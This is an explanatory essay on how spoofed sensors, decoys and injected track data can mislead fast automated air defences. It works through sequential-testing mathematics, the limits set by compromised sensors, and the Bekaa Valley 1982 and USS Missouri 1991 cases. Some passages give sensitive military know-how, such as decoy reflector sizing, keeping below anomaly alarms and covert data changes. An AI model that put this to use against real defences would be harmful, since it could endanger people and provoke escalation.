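# Spoofed sensor data and fast automated military responses: the trade-off between speed and robustness

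## How automated defences decide, and where false data enters

An automated air defence uses radar or another sensor to find approaching aircraft, missiles or drones, and a computer to select which of them to shoot at. Some of these systems fire only with a person's approval, while others can fire on their own. They guard ships, airfields, cities and individual tanks. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the first one, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. By 2017 at least 89 countries had such weapons, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

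Armed forces automate these defences because attacks are fast, but a defence that must act within seconds may fire on a deceptive input before anyone notices the trick. A deceptive input is any signal or object that someone deliberately makes to give a sensor a false reading. Robustness means that a system keeps deciding correctly while someone tries to mislead it. It usually takes extra time, because a crew has to look again or consult another sensor. Several of the best-documented failures were accidents with no enemy deception, but they are still informative because the computer processes a false reading in the same way whatever its origin.

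### From echo to launch

Suppose a warship's radar sends out a pulse and an echo comes back 200 microseconds later from low over the sea. Radio waves travel at the speed of light and cover the distance twice, so the object is 30 km away. This step, called detection, establishes only that the radar received more energy than a threshold the engineers chose. The distance calculation assumes that this energy was the ship's own pulse, reflected off a solid object.

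The choice of threshold affects how many false detections a system reports. Depending on the setting, some counter-drone sensors report birds and airliners, according to *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a Department of Homeland Security briefing for American police and emergency services (UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft system). Traditional air-defence radars filter out slow objects. When crews relax the filter to catch drones, false returns fill the display. Watling and Bronk (2024) report this in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, having watched such radars at work for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute.

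One second later, a new echo puts the object at 29.7 km. The computer joins the two readings into a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed and presumed identity. The track now shows something approaching at 300 metres per second, about 100 seconds away. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how the Aegis combat system on American cruisers and destroyers merges data from several sensors into a single track file. Tracking is based on the assumptions that the detections are real and that successive ones belong to the same object.

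Classification determines what kind of object has been detected, and the test can be very simple. According to SIPRI, Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that many warships carry as a last defence, applies three criteria: whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path hits the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a preset range of speeds. None of these criteria identifies who sent the object. Speed and height are even less informative for drones, because the same airframe can carry either a camera or a bomb. Watling and Bronk therefore recommend comparing radio emissions, flight path, shape and sound, which often requires two or three sensors.

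Identification means working out whose side a detected object belongs to. (The Department of Homeland Security uses the word for a drone's make and model, and Watling and Bronk call this step discrimination.) The usual tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply correctly. *FM 44-46*, a US Army manual, lists the possible results. A correct coded reply means "friend". Without one, the equipment tries a less secure mode, and a reply there means "possible friend". A wrong reply or silence means "unknown". The exchange cannot establish that an object is hostile, so a crew or a computer has to infer that from course, speed and the missing reply. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder gives the same "unknown" result as an enemy aircraft without one. According to SIPRI, IFF is uncommon on close-in guns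 such as Phalanx.

The computer then ranks the tracks by preset parameters. A close-in gun generally takes the most imminent threat, while Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and whether that place is worth an interceptor. After a person or the system itself orders a shot, the fire-control computer calculates an intercept point from the track's position and speed, and the weapon is launched. Some missiles switch on their own radar shortly before impact, a stage engineers call terminal guidance, and depend on that sensor from then on.

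An error made early carries through every later stage. Jacob Simpson made this point about AI-run intelligence systems in *Operations in deception* (2020), published by The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence site. But uncertainty about the original data tends to get lost along the way. A weak, ambiguous echo and a strong one can both appear as the same symbol on a screen, and an officer looking at the symbol has no easy way to trace it back to the echo.

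### Who fires, and how long they have

Many systems offer both a semi-automatic mode, which fires only if a person approves, and an automatic mode, which fires unless a person stops it. Commanders choose between them according to the threat. SIPRI found that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic setting for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and assumed that close-in guns normally run in automatic mode. Some weapons, such as the active protection systems that shoot down anti-tank missiles, must run automatically because a person could not approve the shot in time. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away.

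Semi-automatic mode adds a human check, but its quality depends on the person's state of mind. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes accidentally shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. No deception was involved. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. Officers under stress, who already expected an attack, mistook it for a descending combat aircraft.

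The time budget is the time between first detection and the last moment at which a response is still useful. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, gives flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud ballistic missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. It also gives times for the steps in a response by Patriot, the American system that shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003: 20 seconds to register the launch, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load the data. The total is 50 to 100 seconds. With a slow crew, more than half of a three-minute flight would pass before Patriot launched its own missile.

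Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason, which faced ballistic missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement, told *60 Minutes* that the crew could see a missile one to two minutes before it arrived. That left the captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide how to respond, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*.

The curve of the Earth limits how far away a radar can detect a sea-skimming missile. This distance, in kilometres, is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 7 metres, it is 29 km. Defencyclopedia's *How to shoot down anti-ship missiles* (2014) puts the horizon at about 30 km, which leaves 60 to 120 seconds to respond to a subsonic missile and 20 to 40 seconds to respond to a supersonic one. Isegoria's *They both fly low and move fast*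 quotes a US Navy figure of as little as 10 seconds for the newest low-flying hypersonic missiles.

A small drone is slow but gives little more warning than a faster threat, because radars detect it late. Makers of short-range radars claim to detect small drones at 1 to 2.5 km, according to the Department of Homeland Security. A drone flying at 20 metres per second, a plausible speed for a quadcopter, covers that distance in 50 to 125 seconds. In the department's tests, one short-range radar took a median of 31 seconds, and an average of 57, to fix a drone's position after it came into the radar's line of sight. Much of the available time can therefore pass before anyone starts to work out whose drone it is.

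### Four ways in

The simplest way to feed a defence false data is to put a decoy in front of the sensor. A decoy is an object or cloud of material that produces sensor readings like those of a real target. The echo is genuine and every component works as designed, but the inference that the echo comes from a real target is wrong. The decoy has to match only the few properties that the sensor measures and the rules use, so it need not look like a missile to a person. To meet criteria like those of Phalanx, it needs the right speed and course.

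In spoofing, the attacker sends a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, without needing a physical object. Radar calculates distance from the delay of an echo, so a transmitter that records a pulse and sends back a copy 10 microseconds late creates a false target 1.5 km behind itself. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) surveyed attacks on the radars of self-driving cars. The false echo had to arrive between the end of the outgoing pulse and the first real echo, and the method worked only against slow-moving vehicles. Military radars are different, so these results illustrate the principle but are weak evidence of how easily someone could spoof a warship's radar. Satellite-navigation receivers can also be spoofed. Jamming is a cruder method that drowns the signal in noise, leaving the receiver with nothing usable.

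A third route for false data is the classification step. If a machine-learning model classifies camera or radar images, an attacker can try an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that the model misclassifies it but a person usually would not.

An attacker could also introduce false data through the data link between units, without interfering with any sensor. Air defences increasingly share tracks, so one unit's radar can direct another unit's gun. The Department of Homeland Security describes counter-drone equipment that breaks into the radio link between a drone and its controller and can alter the position data the drone sends back. A similar intrusion into a defence network could insert a track that did not come from any radar echo. The receiving crew would see a position and a speed, and could check them only by pointing its own sensor at the reported position.

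### False presence and false absence

Modas and colleagues sort attacks by whether they aim to add an object, hide one, cause misclassification or counterfeit a signal. For a weapon that has to decide whether to fire, these attacks have two possible results. False presence means the data show a threat that does not exist, such as a radar ghost or a friendly aircraft labelled hostile. False absence means the data omit a real threat or show it as harmless.

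According to Watling and Bronk, Iran's Revolutionary Guards kept an attack drone from being recognised as a threat in January 2024 by sending it along the route of American drones returning to a base in Jordan. The defenders presumed it was one of their own. The Guards intended this deception, which required no counterfeit signal. Simpson suggests that an attacker could use a slower variant against software that watches for unusual activity, by learning how many transport flights a day would raise an alarm and staying below that number.

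Such methods can kill, but they do not make an automated defence fire, because it reacts to tracks and a missing track triggers nothing. A false missile at 30 km gives the defenders the same 100 seconds as a real one, and the same temptation to skip a check. The stakes also favour firing. Bertuccelli compared two mistakes a Patriot crew could make: failing to launch at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Anyone who accepts those figures will set the threshold low and fire when in doubt, which is what an opponent using a convincing false target would want. The comparison also leaves out what happens if the shot starts a wider conflict.

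Hiding real threats from sensors makes false ones more dangerous in one respect. Jamming or low flight can delay detection until the last moment, and a crew that has learned to expect late warnings is less able to question the next one, which may be false.

### What a wrong shot costs

Fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake, can happen without any enemy deception. Watling and Bronk report that Russian and Ukrainian air defences have each caused a large proportion of their own side's losses of larger drones. In an American exercise in March 2024, they saw a counter-drone system classify every friendly soldier's personal radio as a drone and knock out the squadron's communications. These errors were accidental, but an opponent who can provoke them deliberately can do the same damage without using a weapon.

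A false target can also draw a defender into an ambush. Radars transmit signals, and most can be detected from 50% farther away than they can detect anything themselves. A crew that switches on its radar to examine a decoy, or launches at it, reveals its position to any enemy who is listening, and the enemy may then strike the battery.

Decoys can also make defenders waste ammunition. In early 2024 CBS News reported that the US Navy had fired about 100 Standard missiles in the Red Sea campaign, at up to $4 million each, sometimes at drones worth about $10,000. Those drones were real, but a decoy that draws the same interceptor achieves the same cost ratio of 400 to one, without the added expense of a warhead. *Beyond 2019* (sUAS News, 2026) lists decoying and eroding the defender's cost ratio among the uses of massed drones, and gives the Ukrainian air force's count of 656 drones and 73 missiles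 launched by Russia at Ukraine on the night of 2 June 2026. Running short of interceptors may be a bigger problem than their cost. In *Countering the Swarm*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) found that sustained attacks in the Middle East had depleted American interceptor stocks, even though most involved only one or two drones or missiles at a time.

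Escalation is the hardest harm to quantify. A shot at a false target may hit a country that was not in the fight, or the other side may mistake it for an opening attack. A government that wrongly concludes it is under attack may also strike back at a real enemy. Wasting an interceptor on a decoy weakens a battery's defence, but the interceptor can be replaced, while an error that leads to escalation can start a war and cannot be undone.

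### Where AI sits in the chain

Automated defences still rely on fixed rules for much of this work. SIPRI judged in 2017 that the operating principle of air defences had not changed since the Mark 56. The checks described above on speed, IFF codes and predicted landing points all use rules that people wrote in advance. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 briefing describes radio sensors that still find drones by comparing signals with a stored library of known ones.

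Machine learning is used mainly near the start of the chain. Watermolen reports that it now speeds up radar processing for Aegis by filtering out environmental noise, which helps against small drones. The Department of Homeland Security tested a short-range radar whose learned model identifies drones from their speed, the strength of their echo and the faint frequency shifts produced by moving parts such as rotors. The radar located the drone at least once on 65% of flights. Its model classified correctly in 20 of 132 cases, about 15% (11% on the department's slide). A rotating radar with a camera did much better, with the radar classifying 66 of 112 targets and the camera 57. All these figures come from a test range where nobody was trying to fool the equipment.

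Fusion, the merging of data from several sensors into one picture, is less developed. In September 2025, Pettyjohn and Campbell recommended that the Pentagon invest in AI for processing sensor data and for command, which they classed as an emerging capability rather than a proven one. A year later, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce the confusion of missile defence.

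Target ranking is moving faster on the offensive side. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software agents meant to propose targets to American commanders. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics told a Washington hearing in September 2026 that people may be unable to authenticate such targeting fast enough. A tool that only proposes targets formally leaves the decision with a person, much like semi-automatic mode, but that person's approval may be a weak safeguard if proposals arrive within seconds and each takes minutes to check.

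Some weapons use onboard sensors to identify targets in the final phase of flight. Norway's Naval Strike Missile compares the heat image of a ship with a library of stored models, and Britain's Brimstone searches a set area for radar signatures of armoured vehicles and rejects buses and cars. The Department of Homeland Security expects interceptor drones, which chase and ram other drones, to carry their own tracking and targeting sensors. According to SIPRI, no Brimstone mode requires a person to approve the target after launch, although an operator can choose to steer the missile with a laser. If the operator does not use the laser, the missile's radar is the only check against a decoy that matches the stored signature.

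## Why a longer look at one sensor does not expose a deception

A crew that doubts a track usually looks again. This helps when the doubt comes from noise, because random errors seldom repeat many times in a row, but it is nearly useless against a decoy or spoofed signal that produces the same false reading every time.

### Odds, evidence and the cost of a mistake

Suppose a ship meets one hostile object for every 1,000 harmless ones. Before the radar takes any readings of a new object, the odds that it is hostile are 1:1000, called the prior odds. Each reading multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting that reading from a hostile object divided by the chance of getting it from a harmless one. The result is called the posterior odds. A reading that is three times as likely from a hostile object as from a harmless one turns 1:1000 into 3:1000.

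Those odds justify firing only if they exceed the harm of shooting a harmless object divided by the harm of letting a hostile one through. If the first mistake is five times as bad as the second, the crew should hold fire until the odds reach 5:1, a five-in-six chance that the object is hostile. Bertuccelli's death tolls for the two mistakes put a Patriot crew's threshold below 1:100, so low that the crew would fire at objects that were almost certainly harmless.

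The crew also needs a rule for when to stop looking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one during the Second World War and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). According to QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the idea began with a complaint from a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, who thought it wasteful to fix the length of a firing trial in advance when an experienced officer might see the answer after a few hundred rounds. The economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman could not fully solve the problem and took it to Wald.

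Wald's sequential test multiplies the likelihood ratios together as readings arrive. It classifies the object as hostile if the product rises above an upper limit and as harmless if the product falls below a lower limit. Otherwise, it takes another reading. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the limits are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

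These limits do not account for how rare attackers are. Suppose a test never misses a hostile object and wrongly labels only 1 in 1,000 harmless objects as hostile. With 1,000 harmless objects for each hostile one, half the shots it triggered would be at harmless objects. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* describes a Bayesian version that avoids this problem by starting from the prior odds that an object is hostile.

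### Eight readings are enough if nobody is cheating

In a simplified example, a sensor reads an object as either "hostile" or "friendly". It always reads a hostile object as hostile, but noise makes it read a harmless one as hostile a third of the time. Each hostile reading therefore triples the odds that the object is hostile. If the odds start at 1:1000, seven hostile readings in a row raise them to about 2.2:1, and an eighth raises them to 6.6:1, past the threshold of 5:1.

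A single friendly reading clears an object, because a hostile object never produces one. Most harmless objects are cleared after one and a half readings on average. At one reading per second, confirming a real attacker takes eight seconds, which just fits into the 9 to 15 seconds that the captain of USS Mason had to decide.

The numbers are invented, but the base rate is not extreme. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly aircraft outnumbered hostile missiles by about 4,000 to 1.

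### The ceiling

Now suppose there is a probability q of 1% that an opponent is faking a harmless situation to look hostile, and that the sensor reads a fake as hostile every time. Out of 1,000 harmless situations, ten are faked and 990 are not. Each reading clears about two-thirds of the remaining unfaked situations. After eight readings, fewer than one of these is left on average, but all ten fakes remain, along with the one real attacker.

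After n hostile readings, the likelihood ratio is

1 / (q + (1 − q)/3ⁿ).

As n grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the ratio rises towards its upper limit of 1/q, which is 100. With prior odds of 1:1000, the posterior odds therefore never pass 1:10, however long the crew waits. They already reach 1:10.2 after eight readings, so further readings add almost nothing.

The odds can never exceed the prior odds divided by q. To reach 5:1 with this sensor alone, the crew would need either a q below 1 in 5,000 or higher prior odds. In the middle of a real raid, the prior odds might be 1:2, and a q of 1% would then allow odds of up to 50:1. The same sensor may therefore be good enough during an attack but far from adequate on a quiet day.

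Persistent accidental faults have the same effect. An aircraft with a broken transponder fails to answer the tenth IFF interrogation just as it failed to answer the first, so ten unanswered interrogations provide little more evidence than one.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found a similar ceiling in police line-ups. They used an experimental result that witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and assumed that they picked an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then added a 1% chance that the police had run the line-up so badly that 90% of witnesses would choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses could establish guilt with 95% certainty, and past a certain point each further witness who agreed made guilt less likely. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so a long unbroken run of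 agreement suggests that something is wrong with the line-up.

A radar crew could use the same clue. Suppose a real attacker reads as hostile only nine times in ten, while a fake does so every time. An unbroken run of hostile readings then raises the odds of a real attack to about 1:21 after six readings, but by the twentieth the odds have fallen to 1:82. The opponent can remove the clue by building a few errors into the fake.

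### When only some of the readings are false

Waiting does help if the opponent can falsify only part of the data. A spoofer may occasionally lose contact with the receiver, or a decoy may drift out of the beam, and the sensor's accurate readings during those gaps provide information about the true situation.

Wald's original test handles even this badly. According to *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024), a single reading whose likelihood ratio is close to zero or infinity can ruin the whole product. In the worked example, one forged friendly reading would make the test classify a real attacker as friendly. In 1965, the statistician Peter Huber proposed capping the weight of each reading in both directions. A friendly reading might then divide the odds by at most 20, and a few further hostile readings could outweigh it.

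The right cap depends on what share of the readings is false, and a small mistake about that share can be serious. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, constructed cases in which a test is designed for slightly too small a share and, as readings accumulate, its false-alarm and miss rates approach a total of 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Assuming slightly too large a share is safer but can multiply the number of readings required. They chose these cases to show how badly a test can fail, so the cases are little guide to how a typical radar would perform. They also proved that a sufficiently small share of false readings hardly changes the number required.

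Watching a sensor for longer can also delay the response to an attack already under way. Software that searches control systems for injected data may check a window of recent readings instead of only the latest one. In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025), a test that looks back over two readings reacts quickly. A much longer window slows the test and also raises the alarm threshold, because the quantity the test measures varies more over a longer period.

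### What a second channel adds

An independent channel, such as a heat camera beside a radar, is a second source of evidence that an opponent would have to spoof separately. Suppose each channel has the same noise as before and its own 1% chance of being faked, and that noise and fakes in one channel are unrelated to those in the other. The two likelihood ratios then multiply. After five hostile readings on each channel, each ratio is about 71, and their product, roughly 5,050, brings the odds just past 5:1.

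| Hostile readings per channel | One channel, no fakes | One channel, 1% fakes | Two channels, 1% fakes on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:333 | 1:340 | 1:116 |
| 3 | 1:37 | 1:47 | 1:2.2 |
| 5 | 1:4.1 | 1:14 | 5.0:1 |
| 8 | 6.6:1 | 1:10.2 | 9.7:1 |
| 20 | 3.5 million:1 | 1:10 | 10:1 |

Since both channels collect readings at the same time, this takes five seconds. The single sensor needed eight seconds without deception, and with deception it never reached the required odds. The second channel makes the defence faster and more robust, but it requires more equipment and ten readings in total instead of eight. With two channels, the odds still cannot exceed 10:1. A third channel would raise that limit to 1000:1 and bring the odds to 9.8:1 after three readings per channel.

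The second channel saves time only if it is already observing. If the crew first has to turn a camera or call another ship, that may take longer than the three seconds saved.

The gain in robustness disappears if one opponent can fake both channels together. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is happening, the odds can no longer reach even 1:1. Odds of 5:1 are possible only if the chance is below about 1 in 10,000. Two radars are therefore a poor pair, because a balloon with a metal reflector appears large on both. Two ships that share one track have only one channel between them, even though each displays it on its own screen. American missile-warning centres look for agreement between infrared satellites and ground radars, which detect different physical effects.

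### What theory proves about compromised sensors

In the worked example, each channel is probably honest. A harsher model assumes that the opponent controls some of the sensors and that the defender knows how many but not which. Li, Mo and Hao (2019) analysed a sequential test under these conditions in *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (a "Byzantine" component is one that may behave in any way). They proved that when c of the s sensors are compromised, no decision rule can do better in the long run than s − 2c honest sensors would.

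The proof uses an attack in which the attacker makes c sensors behave as if the situation were hostile when it is harmless, and a different set of c sensors behave as if it were harmless when it is hostile. Those 2c sensors then produce the same kind of data in both situations, so only the others carry any information. Each compromised sensor effectively cancels an uncompromised one. Five sensors with one compromised therefore perform like three, and need about five-thirds as many readings as five uncompromised sensors to reach a given low error rate. If one of only two sensors is compromised, their data cannot help distinguish the two situations.

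Precautions against such attacks may also slow a defence when nobody is interfering with it. Ren, Yan and Mo (2017), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, compared how well a decision rule performs with no attacker and against the worst attacker who knows the rule. Improving one result generally worsens the other. In some cases, such as when the readings follow bell curves that differ only in their average, a single rule achieves the best possible result on both measures, so robustness does not always slow the decision.

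A warning radar has a slightly different task, because it watches an ordinary scene for hours until something changes at an unknown moment. Statisticians call this quickest change detection, and the standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum). It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. For the sensor in the worked example, this amounts to counting hostile readings in a row. At one reading per second, an alarm that requires ten in a row goes off by mistake about once a day, and one that requires 15 does so about once in eight months. Five seconds of extra delay make false alarms 243 times rarer because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

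A single compromised sensor removes this advantage. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, considered three or more sensors that report to a control centre, with an attacker in control of one. That sensor constantly reports a strong signal, regardless of what is happening. If the centre pools all the data in a single CUSUM, it has to set the alarm limit extremely high to keep false alarms rare, so a real change takes much longer to trigger the alarm. This delay grows in direct proportion to the time between false alarms, and their formulas imply that it is at least a third of that time. A centre that allowed only one false alarm a month would need ten days or more to notice an attack.

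Bayraktar and Lai propose running a separate CUSUM test for each sensor, ignoring the first alarm and acting on the second. A single compromised sensor can then neither trigger the system nor silence it, and the delay again grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Detection still takes longer than it would if three honest sensors pooled their data. When false alarms are very rare, Bayraktar and Lai's upper bound on the delay with three sensors is about six times the delay of the pooled honest sensors.

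With more sensors, the centre can recover some of that time. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) allows for several compromised sensors and for honest ones that do not see the change. One of its rules drops the highest CUSUM totals, one for each sensor that could be compromised, and adds up the rest. With five sensors, one compromised and four that see the change, this rule is about three times as fast as waiting for the second alarm. With only three sensors, waiting for the second alarm is faster. All the rules in the paper need more honest sensors that see the change than compromised ones. The theorems apply when false alarms are very rare and the honest sensors' noise is unrelated, so they show how delay grows but cannot predict a battery's delay in seconds.

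### The opponent chooses q

The opponent decides how often to fake, so q is not a fixed number like the rate of broken transponders, although it has been treated as one so far. Faking is more attractive when it is likely to draw a response, so q rises as a system becomes easier to trigger. At the Red Sea cost ratio of 400 to one, a decoy pays for itself even if only one in 400 draws a missile.

A defence that adopts the 1:100 threshold will fire after three hostile readings if q is 1%, because the odds are then 1:47. For every real attacker, it also fires at about 37 harmless objects that it has misread and at all ten fakes. Waiting for eight readings would spare nearly all of the 37 harmless objects but none of the fakes. If the opponent sees this and raises q to 10%, there are 100 fakes for each attacker, and the true odds can never quite reach 1:100. A defender who knew this would stop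 firing on this sensor's evidence, even at such a lenient threshold, but one who still believed q was 1% would keep firing.

Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*, recommend game theory for such problems, treating attacker and defender as players who respond to each other. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In this model, a second channel also lowers q, because the opponent has less reason to fake one sensor if doing so no longer triggers a shot.

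An opponent who wants to stay hidden can adapt too. In Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, the attacker knows how rare the defender wants false alarms to be and makes the change in the data correspondingly faint. CUSUM's detection delay then becomes as long, in order of magnitude, as the time between false alarms, even though no sensor is compromised. Because the attacker has to keep the activity slight, this approach suits slow infiltration, such as Simpson's example of adding a few transport flights a day, much better than a missile attack.

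### When time runs out

Wald's test has no deadline, but a decision about a missile does. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) developed tests in which a late answer is worth less than an early one, or worth nothing. They note that the strategy that gathers evidence fastest in the long run can do worse when the test must finish by a fixed time. The best strategy depends on the time elapsed as well as the evidence so far. These tests keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit whenever they stop, but only if harmless situations produce the readings the designer expected, a condition that faked readings break.

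Frazier and Yu proved in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that the evidence required for a decision should fall as the deadline approaches. At first, an observer should wait for strong evidence for either answer. The upper and lower thresholds then move towards each other until they meet, when the observer has to choose. The result holds when missing the deadline is at least half as bad as a wrong answer, which is a safe assumption when a missile is approaching. Their model treats both kinds of wrong answer as equally bad, so the thresholds meet at even odds. For a crew that considers firing wrongly five times as bad as failing to fire at a real threat, they would meet at odds of 5:1 that the threat is real.

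Suppose this crew has two independent channels but time for only four readings on each. When time runs out, the odds are 2:1 that the object is hostile. By the crew's own estimate of the harm each kind of mistake would do, it should still hold fire. If the crew has not decided by then, the system fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

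## Decoys that drew fire in the Bekaa Valley in 1982 and on USS Missouri in 1991

On 9 June 1982, Syrian missile crews in Lebanon fired most of their ready missiles at drones that Israel had sent to imitate attacking aircraft on radar. Israeli forces then destroyed nearly all of the batteries. On 25 February 1991, an automatic gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett reportedly fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and some of the rounds hit the battleship. Missouri's crew had meant the chaff to deceive an Iraqi missile, and it drew Jarrett's fire by accident.

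### The attack in the Bekaa Valley

The SA-6, a Soviet-made surface-to-air missile, had done great damage to the Israeli air force in the 1973 war. Syria had 19 SA-6 batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley when Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982 to fight the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a case study for American officers, reconstructs the Israeli attack on the batteries from published sources. Israel had not declassified the operation, so some steps are probable rather than certain.

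The Israelis knew where the Syrian missile batteries were before they attacked. The SA-6 is mobile, but Syrian crews had left theirs dug in for more than a year, and small Israeli drones photographed the positions. The crews also switched on their radars often, and used more of them than they needed when practising. Other drones recorded the transmissions, which showed the Israelis which frequencies to jam and how to aim missiles that home in on a radar's signal.

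Israel had also held exercises near its northern border for 13 months. The PLO and the Syrians reacted to the first five as though an invasion had begun, but then stopped reacting, and the ninth was the actual invasion. Each harmless exercise had made the next build-up seem less likely to be an attack, so the false alarms helped Israel even though, unlike the decoys, they drew no fire.

The attack on the batteries began with slow reconnaissance drones, which the Syrians were used to seeing and probably ignored. A large group of decoy drones followed, some launched from aircraft and some from the ground. On radar, their speed and appearance were much closer to those of attack aircraft.

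A small drone can return a large echo if it carries a suitable reflector. One common design has three triangular metal plates that meet at right angles, like the corner of a box, and send a radar pulse straight back to its source. Its radar cross-section, the apparent size of an object to a radar, is at most 4πa⁴/(3λ²), where a is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and λ is the radar's wavelength. With 30 cm edges and a 3 cm wavelength, the maximum is about 38 square metres, larger than the cross-section of many fighters seen from the front.

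The decoys flew in with the afternoon sun behind them. The glare hampered the optical sights that the Syrians could otherwise have used to guide their missiles, so the crews depended more on radar. In effect, the Israelis weakened the optical channel, which was independent of radar, just before they sent false data through the radar channel.

The Syrian crews switched on their radars and launched most of their available missiles. An Israeli Boeing 707 full of radio receivers confirmed that the radars were transmitting and that the batteries had begun to reload. The batteries were briefly easy to find and unable to shoot back effectively, and Israeli commanders started the second phase.

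Jammers on aircraft, helicopters and the ground blinded the radars, and rockets scattered chaff to clutter the screens further. Artillery shelled the sites while observers corrected its aim using television pictures from a drone. F-4 fighters then launched anti-radiation missiles, which follow a radar's transmissions back to the antenna.

In the third phase, commanders worked out which sites still functioned and sent other aircraft through the undefended gaps to bomb those sites from several directions at once. The surviving crews launched missiles without radar guidance and missed. They lit smoke fires too late to hide the sites, and the smoke showed pilots where to aim. In what Clary calls "the ultimate act of futility", some crews finally switched off their remaining radars.

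By Clary's count, the attack destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries in ten minutes, and Israel lost no aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) puts the number destroyed at 19. The figures may cover different periods, since Israeli aircraft reportedly destroyed the last two batteries the next day. Counts of Syrian aircraft shot down also vary. Clary reports that Israel shot down 23 fighters in the air battle that followed the attack and 85 aircraft by the end of the operation, while other accounts put the first day's total at 29.

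### How much the decoys contributed

The decoys led the batteries to empty their launchers and keep their radars transmitting at a time Israel had chosen. The artillery and bombers did not need decoys to find the batteries, because Israel already had the positions, and the jammers used frequencies recorded beforehand.

If Israel had sent no decoys, its first aircraft would have met loaded launchers, and its anti-radiation missiles might have had fewer radar signals to follow. Israel would probably still have destroyed most of the batteries, but with losses of its own. If the Syrians had moved their batteries regularly, the decoys could have drawn just as many missiles, and the radars would still have given away their new positions by transmitting. But much of the artillery fire would have landed on empty ground, and a battery that moved again after firing might have survived. Clary calls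 the failure to move the most fundamental Syrian mistake, ahead of the careless use of radar.

Nobody can calculate how much the decoys contributed, because the Israelis used all their methods together and only once. The decoys probably did more to prevent Israeli losses than to increase the number of batteries destroyed. They contributed little to the air battle. Syrian pilots relied on ground controllers for direction, and Israeli jammers cut the radio links. Israeli fighters then attacked from the side, where the Syrian aircraft's warning receivers could not detect a radar-guided missile.

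The Israelis cautioned against drawing general lessons. They had more aircraft than the Syrians, they kept the initiative throughout, and their targets did not move.

### What the Syrian crews could have done

Holding fire would have saved the crews' missiles, and keeping the radars off as well would have left the anti-radiation missiles no signal to follow. But it would have been dangerous, because Israel had invaded three days before and a large formation was likely to be a real raid. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 20 km in 80 seconds, so a crew that spent that time looking for a second source of evidence might have been bombed before it found one. Keeping the radars off also would not have hidden batteries that Israeli drones had already photographed.

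It was also reasonable to fire at some of the drones. Wasting a missile on a decoy is a small loss compared with losing a battery to a bomber that its crew mistook for a decoy. The harmful decision was to fire nearly everything at the first wave. Suppose a battery has 12 ready missiles, each with an even chance of hitting. Firing all of them at a real raid brings down six aircraft on average, while firing eight brings down four and leaves four missiles in reserve. Holding those four back means two fewer hits on average if the first wave is real, but if it is false, the battery can still defend itself while it reloads.

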